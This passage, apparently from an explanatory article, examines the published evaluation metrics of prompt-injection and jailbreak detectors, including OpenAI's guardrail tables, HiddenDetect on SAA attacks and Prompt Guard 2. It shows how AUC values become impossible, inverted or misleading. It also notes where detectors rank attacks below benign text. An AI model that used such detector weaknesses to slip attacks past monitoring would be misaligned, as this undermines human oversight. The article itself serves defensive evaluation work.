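A later version of OpenAI's table has more zeros. It covers 1,486 attacks, from AgentDojo and a synthetic set, but only 97 benign traces. One false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 1.03%, so "recall at 1% FPR" means recall before the first false alarm. The last column gives the number of false alarms implied by the precision.

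| Model | AUC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 1% FPR | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9931 | 0.9992 | 0.5845 | No whole number fits |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9536 | 0.9951 | 0.0000 | 7 of 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9794 | 0.9973 | 0.0000 | 4 of 97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9865 | 0.9986 | 0.0000 | 2 of 97 |

The default model caught at least 95% of attacks with two false alarms, yet its recall at 1% is listed as zero. A yes/no detector would produce the same row as GPT-4.1. If all 1,486 attacks and four benign traces had the same top score, precision would be 1,486/1,490 = 0.9973, and the AUC would be (1 + 1 − 4/97)/2 = 0.9794. GPT-4.1's confidence values may therefore have added nothing to its verdicts. The GPT-5 row doesn't fit the stated number of traces, so the counts may not be exact for every model.

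### Finer scores and nearby points

A developer who can read a model's token probabilities can use them instead of a stated confidence, as Liu did with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These probabilities vary almost continuously, so few texts get the same score and the developer can set the threshold much more precisely.

However, the ranking may not improve. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that the two kinds of confidence were only weakly correlated on individual questions, so token probabilities aren't just a more precise version of the stated number. Which kind is better also seems to depend on the model. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Claude 2's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than its token probabilities did, while Claude 1 was worse than OpenAI's models at stating its confidence. Those results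 concern calibration rather than ranking, and the models are old, so a developer should draw an ROC curve for each kind of confidence, using the same attacks and benign texts.

Some commercial models don't give access to token probabilities, so a detector built on one may have to use the confidence the model states. Dai and Wang recommend asking for a confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. In all the models they tested, the 0 to 20 scale made stated confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their measure wasn't recall at a strict false positive limit, and a scale with 21 values won't necessarily provide a threshold with a false positive rate near 1%.

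Whatever kind of score a detector gives, an evaluator can publish the achievable points on either side of the target false-positive rate, along with the number of texts used to measure them. GPT-4.1-nano catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 0% and 85–90% of attacks at 1.6%. The 1.6% rate comes from eight false alarms among 500 traces, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 3.1%, so the true rate could be below the 1% limit. The later test can't show whether any model meets that limit, because even a detector with no false alarms on its 97 benign traces could have a true rate of 3%.

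## How do wrong and impossible AUC values arise, and how can a reader catch them?

An AUC has to lie between 0 and 1, so a value outside that range is a calculation or printing error. Most wrong values are inside the range, and a reader can catch some of them by checking the AUC against the other published figures. A value below 0.5 isn't necessarily a mistake, because some detectors score certain attacks lower than benign texts.

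### Why the range is 0 to 1

Four attacks and six benign texts make 24 pairs, and each pair adds 1, ½ or 0 to the sum, so the sum is between 0 and 24. Dividing it by 24 gives an AUC between 0 and 1. The same limits hold for any *A* attacks and *B* benign texts. If the scores are unrelated to whether a text is an attack, the attack in a pair is as likely to score higher as lower, so the expected AUC is 0.5.

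This proof assumes nothing about the scores, which can be negative, larger than 1 or badly calibrated, but it requires at least one attack and one benign text. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists AUC as undefined when either class is empty. This can happen when an evaluator calculates a separate AUC for each source of traffic and one source contains no attacks.

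Software may return a number for an undefined quantity. For example, precision is undefined when a detector flags nothing. Baygin and colleagues found that the Python library scikit-learn then returns 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one setting.

### Calculations that go above 1

In the ten-text example, the attack scores higher in 19 pairs. An evaluator who divides by 4 × 4 = 16 instead of 4 × 6 = 24 gets an impossible AUC of 1.19. Dividing by 6 × 6 = 36 is the same kind of mistake but gives 0.53, which looks possible.

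Wrong units cause larger errors. The area is 19 if both axes of the ROC curve show counts instead of rates, and 7,917 if both show percentages. A printed AUC of 79.2 is probably 0.792 written as a percentage.

Points in the wrong order can also produce a wrong AUC. Programs often calculate the area by multiplying the width of each step by its average height and adding the results. The detector with three possible scores in the previous section had points at (0%, 0%), (17%, 50%), (50%, 100%) and (100%, 100%), and an AUC of 0.792. If the middle two points are swapped, the line runs right to 50%, back to 17%, and right again to 100%. A program that counts every width as positive returns 1.125, while one that subtracts the step to the left returns 0.625. If all four points are in reverse order, the second program returns −0.792.

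On a forum for the data-mining program RapidMiner, TCB reported in *AUC greater than 1* that ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on ten different parts of the data in turn, gave average AUCs such as 1.06. TCB saw this only with EvoSVM models, whose precision and recall looked sensible. The only person to reply guessed that the model's confidence values were wrong. Odd confidence values may have triggered the problem, but they can't explain it by themselves, because an AUC calculated by counting pairs stays between 0 and 1 for any scores. At least one of the ten AUCs must have been above 1 for the average to be 1.06, so the program must have miscalculated an area.

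RapidMiner also produced a wrong value that looked possible. In *AUC > 1?*, a discussion started by wessel, another user described a decision tree that classified every test case correctly but got an AUC of 0.5. Its ROC curve went straight up the left side and along the top, so the area should have been 1. The optimistic and pessimistic AUCs were both 1, and the half-credit value must lie between them. A straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right would give 0.5, so the program may have skipped the top left corner. A RapidMiner expert first defended the result as a product of interpolation, then agreed to have a developer look at it.

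Neither case involved a prompt-injection or jailbreak detector. The AUCs quoted for such detectors in the earlier sections are all between 0 and 1. No published evaluation of such a detector is known to contain an impossible value, though a wider search might find one that does.

### Intervals that go past 1

A result of "0.99 ± 0.02" seems to allow an AUC of 1.01, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. The estimate of 0.99 is possible, but the interval extends too far because the usual formula adds and subtracts the same amount, typically 1.96 standard errors, even though an AUC of 0.99 has much less room for error above it than below.

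One solution is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which has no upper limit, and then convert it back to AUC. On the log-odds scale, the half-width is 0.02 / (0.99 × 0.01) = 2.02, and the converted interval runs from 0.93 to 0.999. Cutting the original interval off at 1 would leave the lower end at 0.97, which probably makes the AUC look more certain than it is.

Another solution is a percentile bootstrap. The evaluator repeatedly draws texts at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the AUC each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. Each AUC is between 0 and 1, so the interval is too. But if every attack in the test set scores higher than every benign text, every redrawn set has an AUC of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1 even if the test set has only ten texts.

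True-positive rates have the same problem. If a detector catches 38 of 40 attacks, the simple formula gives an interval from 88% to 102%. Baygin and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100% and here goes from 83.5% to 98.6%. The Wilson interval is meant for proportions of independent texts, so it doesn't apply to an AUC, which is calculated from overlapping pairs.

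A shaded band on a ROC graph can also rise above 100%. wessel's original question was about such a band, which RapidMiner had drawn as the mean of ten curves plus and minus one standard deviation. Suppose that at some false-positive rate, nine of the curves have a true-positive rate of 100% and the tenth has 50%. The mean is 95% and the standard deviation is 16 percentage points, so the top of the band is at 111%, although no curve went above 100%. As wessel suggested, drawing all ten curves with their average in bold would avoid this.

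### AUCs below 0.5

Reversing either the labels or the scores changes an AUC to 1 minus its value, so the AUC in the ten-text example would become 0.208. This mistake is easy to make with a model like Prompt Guard 2, which outputs separate probabilities for "benign" and "malicious". Using the "benign" probability as the score would turn Meta's AUC of 0.998 into 0.002. A value that close to zero on a reasonably large test set almost certainly comes from a reversal, because a detector has to separate the classes very well to get nearly every pair wrong.

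Values just below 0.5 may only reflect chance. For a useless detector whose scores don't tie, the standard error of the AUC is:

√[(A + B + 1) / (12 × A × B)]

With 50 attacks and 50 benign texts, the standard error is 0.058, so about 95% of useless detectors would get an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61. With 500 of each, the range is 0.46 to 0.54. Abbasi and colleagues found AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52 when they moved detectors from one benchmark to another, which fits guessing better than inversion.

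HiddenDetect's AUC of 0.090 on SAA attacks against Llama-3 is much too low for chance. Reversed labels don't explain it either. Tehabsim and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.591 for the same detector and chat model over all twelve attack families, which means the other eleven averaged 0.64. Flipping the scores would raise the AUC on SAA to 0.910 but lower the average of the other families to 0.36. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, HiddenDetect's AUCs on SAA were 0.765 and 0.892. (The study used an adaptation of HiddenDetect, so these results may not apply to the original.)

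This looks like a real inversion, in which the detector gives SAA prompts lower suspicion scores than benign ones. Tehabsim and colleagues found something similar in MTK, which counts how many malicious reference prompts are closer to a text than its nearest benign ones. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, this count was lower for SAA prompts than for benign prompts, so a detector that used it as a score would have ranked the attacks below the benign prompts. MTK flags unusual patterns in either direction, which helps explain its AUC of 0.918 on SAA with Llama-3.

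An evaluator can turn an AUC of 0.090 into 0.910 by flipping the detector's scores. If evaluators flip every result below 0.5, no detector can score below 0.5, and one that guesses at random will usually score above it. With 50 attacks and 50 benign texts, its average AUC after flipping would be about 0.55.

Flipping the scores for one attack family is even less realistic, because an operator would have to know that a prompt was an SAA attack before deciding how to read its score. Flipping scores for every text can do more harm than good, as with HiddenDetect. In Liu's tests of ProtectAI v2, it would raise the AUC on BIPIA from 0.32 to 0.68 but lower it on AgentDojo from 0.82 to 0.18.

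An evaluator can fairly correct a coding mistake, such as using the "benign" probability when the documentation says to use "malicious", but must apply the correction to every test set. If nobody knows which score direction is right, the evaluator should decide using separate data before running the test.

### Perfect scores and mislabeled areas

An AUC of exactly 1.000 can be correct. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, the perplexity baseline reached 1.000 on SAA with three of the four chat models. But 500 prompts that share one request provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated attacks. Across all twelve families, the baseline's average AUC on these three models ranged from 0.57 to 0.60.

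A perfect AUC on a tiny test set means very little. With three attacks and three benign texts, a detector that scores texts at random gets a perfect AUC 5% of the time. A detector with a true AUC of 0.95 gets one at least 55% of the time, because each of the nine attack-benign pairs has a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, so the chance of any error is at most 45%.

Duplicates and other leaks from the training data can also produce near-perfect results. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes several papers that claimed almost perfect prediction of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. A later study traced the results of 11 papers to data leakage, which *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) attributes to misuse of a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer class.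 If researchers create these examples before splitting their data, near-copies of test cases can end up in the training set. The same could happen if a team writes ten paraphrases of each attack and then splits them at random.

Sometimes a correct value is mislabeled. A reported "AUC" may be the area under the precision-recall curve rather than the ROC curve, and the difference is hard to notice on a balanced test set. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues with 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the ROC AUC was 0.866 and the average precision was 0.884.

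Even a correctly labeled AUPRC depends on how the software calculates it. When Baygin and colleagues used 99 copies of each negative case and rounded the scores to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230, but joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gave an area of 0.412. With unrounded scores, the two methods differed by only 0.001.

Partial AUC can cause more confusion. A detector that catches an average of 85% of attacks across false-positive rates from 0 to 10% has a partial AUC of 0.085. A reader who mistook this for an ordinary AUC would think the detector was inverted.

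*PIDS-Bench* clearly labels its figures as partial AUCs up to a 10% false-positive rate. It reports 0.850 for DeBERTa and 0.937 for DistilBERT, which must be rescaled values because the raw area can't exceed 0.10. Their meaning depends on the rescaling method. If 0.850 is the area divided by 0.10, DeBERTa catches an average of 85% of attacks over that range. If it is McClish's standardized value, the average is 71.5%.

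### Could one test have produced all the figures?

A single operating point limits the possible AUC. In an example from Sameni, a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 25% allow any AUC from 0.60 to 0.95. A reported AUC outside those limits can't have come from the same scores and texts as the operating point. The limits are narrower for good detectors. For example, a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% require an AUC of at least 0.980.

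A reader can check whether an AUC is possible when the test set is very small. Each pair of one attack and one benign text adds 1, 0 or, for a tie, one half to a total, and the AUC is that total divided by the number of pairs. With four attacks and six benign texts, the AUC can be 0.792 or 0.813 but not 0.80. With 50 of each, the possible values are only 0.0002 apart, so nearly any AUC passes the check.

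Published accuracy, precision and recall have to come from whole numbers of texts. Fazekas and Kovács's method tries every combination of true positives and true negatives to find one that reproduces all the published figures within rounding. Their free Python package, mlscorecheck, does this for 20 measures.

In their example, a classifier gets 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases right. Its accuracy is 931/1,100, or 0.8464, which passes the check. An accuracy of 0.8474 fails because it falls between the values for 932 correct answers (0.8473) and 933 (0.8482). Kovács and Fazekas report that these methods exposed a flaw that biased the ranking of algorithms in almost all of more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retina images.

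A simpler check needs only a calculator. Accuracy is an average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (TNR), which is 1 − FPR, weighted by the share of each class:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Accuracy therefore has to lie between the two rates. A paper that reports an accuracy of 95%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 92% contains a mistake, unless the figures come from different tests. The formula also gives the share of attacks in the test set:

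π = (accuracy − TNR) / (TPR − TNR)

In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the accuracy is 83%, the true-positive rate 95% and the true-negative rate 80%, so 20% of cases are positive. Allowing for rounding, the share could be between 13% and 27%. If a paper with these figures said that half its test set was attacks, a reader would have good reason to ask for the counts. But if the two rates are as close as 90% and 91%, rounding alone makes any share possible.

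A failed check can mean that the assumed test setup is wrong rather than the scores. Fazekas and Kovács call the inconsistencies found by their method certain, but the method only shows that the scores and the assumed setup can't both be right. Baygin and colleagues averaged scores over five folds of a dataset with 20.0% positive cases, and the averages implied 21.3%. The package flagged the averages as inconsistent when they were entered as scores from a single test set, but accepted them as averages over folds. Averages over attack families of different sizes can cause the same false alarm.

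The package's classifier tests use measures calculated from labels, and AUC is not one of them. To check an AUC, a reader still needs the limits that an operating point places on it.

### GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's jailbreak table

OpenAI tested its jailbreak guardrail with four models on a random sample of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. Two versions of the documentation give the same figures:

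| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.813 | 0.999 | 0.928 |
| Precision at 80% recall | 0.993 | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 0.993 | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 0.993 | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.997 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-5-mini's AUC looks too low for a model with a precision of 0.832 at 95% recall. When half the texts are attacks, the earlier formula for the false-positive rate becomes:

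FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

At 95% recall, this gives a false-positive rate of 0.95 × 0.168/0.832 = 19.2%, and the AUC could be anywhere from 0.768 to 0.990. The three precision figures are the same, so they probably describe one threshold, and its recall could be higher than 95%. At 100% recall, the false-positive rate would be 20.2% and the AUC at least 0.798. The reported AUC of 0.813 is possible in both cases, but close to the minimum.

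Ties alone can't explain such a low value. If all the conversations flagged at this threshold had the same score, and all the others shared a lower one, the AUC would be between 0.88 and 0.90. The benign conversations above the threshold must therefore tend to score higher than the attacks.

A reader can estimate the size of this effect from the AUC. Recall is at least 95% to the right of a 19.2% false-positive rate, so that part of the curve contributes at least 0.95 × 0.808 = 0.768 to the AUC. That leaves at most 0.045 for the part to the left, so average recall there is no more than 0.045/0.192, or 24%. The 400 or so highest-scoring benign conversations therefore outscore, on average, at least three-quarters of the attacks, with ties counting half.

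This also fits the recall of zero at a 1% false-positive rate. That rate allows 20 false alarms among 2,000 benign conversations, so one or two benign texts with unusually high scores can't explain the zero recall, though they could in OpenAI's test with 97 benign traces.

OpenAI doesn't explain the result, but it may arise because the guardrail asks the model for both a verdict and a confidence. If GPT-5-mini sometimes wrote 0.95 to mean that it was sure a conversation was harmless, and the evaluation used this number as the score, those conversations would rank above many attacks. Flipping every score couldn't fix this, because only some would be reversed. Checking this explanation would require the individual verdicts and confidences.

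The default model, GPT-4.1-mini, reaches 90% recall with a false-positive rate of about 3%, but its precision at 95% recall is 0.500. In a balanced sample, that precision means it flags benign conversations at the same rate as attacks, so an operator who wanted to catch 95% of these attacks would have to flag at least 95% of the benign conversations.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly on the same test, but the test may have been easy. GPT-4.1 had written the benign conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, while about three-quarters of the attacks in the pool came from one collection, Red Queen. Differences in style between these sources could have helped the models tell attacks from benign conversations.

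In one version of its documentation, OpenAI recommends raising the threshold from 0.7 to between 0.8 and 0.9 to reduce false positives, and notes that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. Judging by the table, this would work badly for GPT-5-mini, because halving its false-positive rate from about 19% would mean missing more than half of the attacks.
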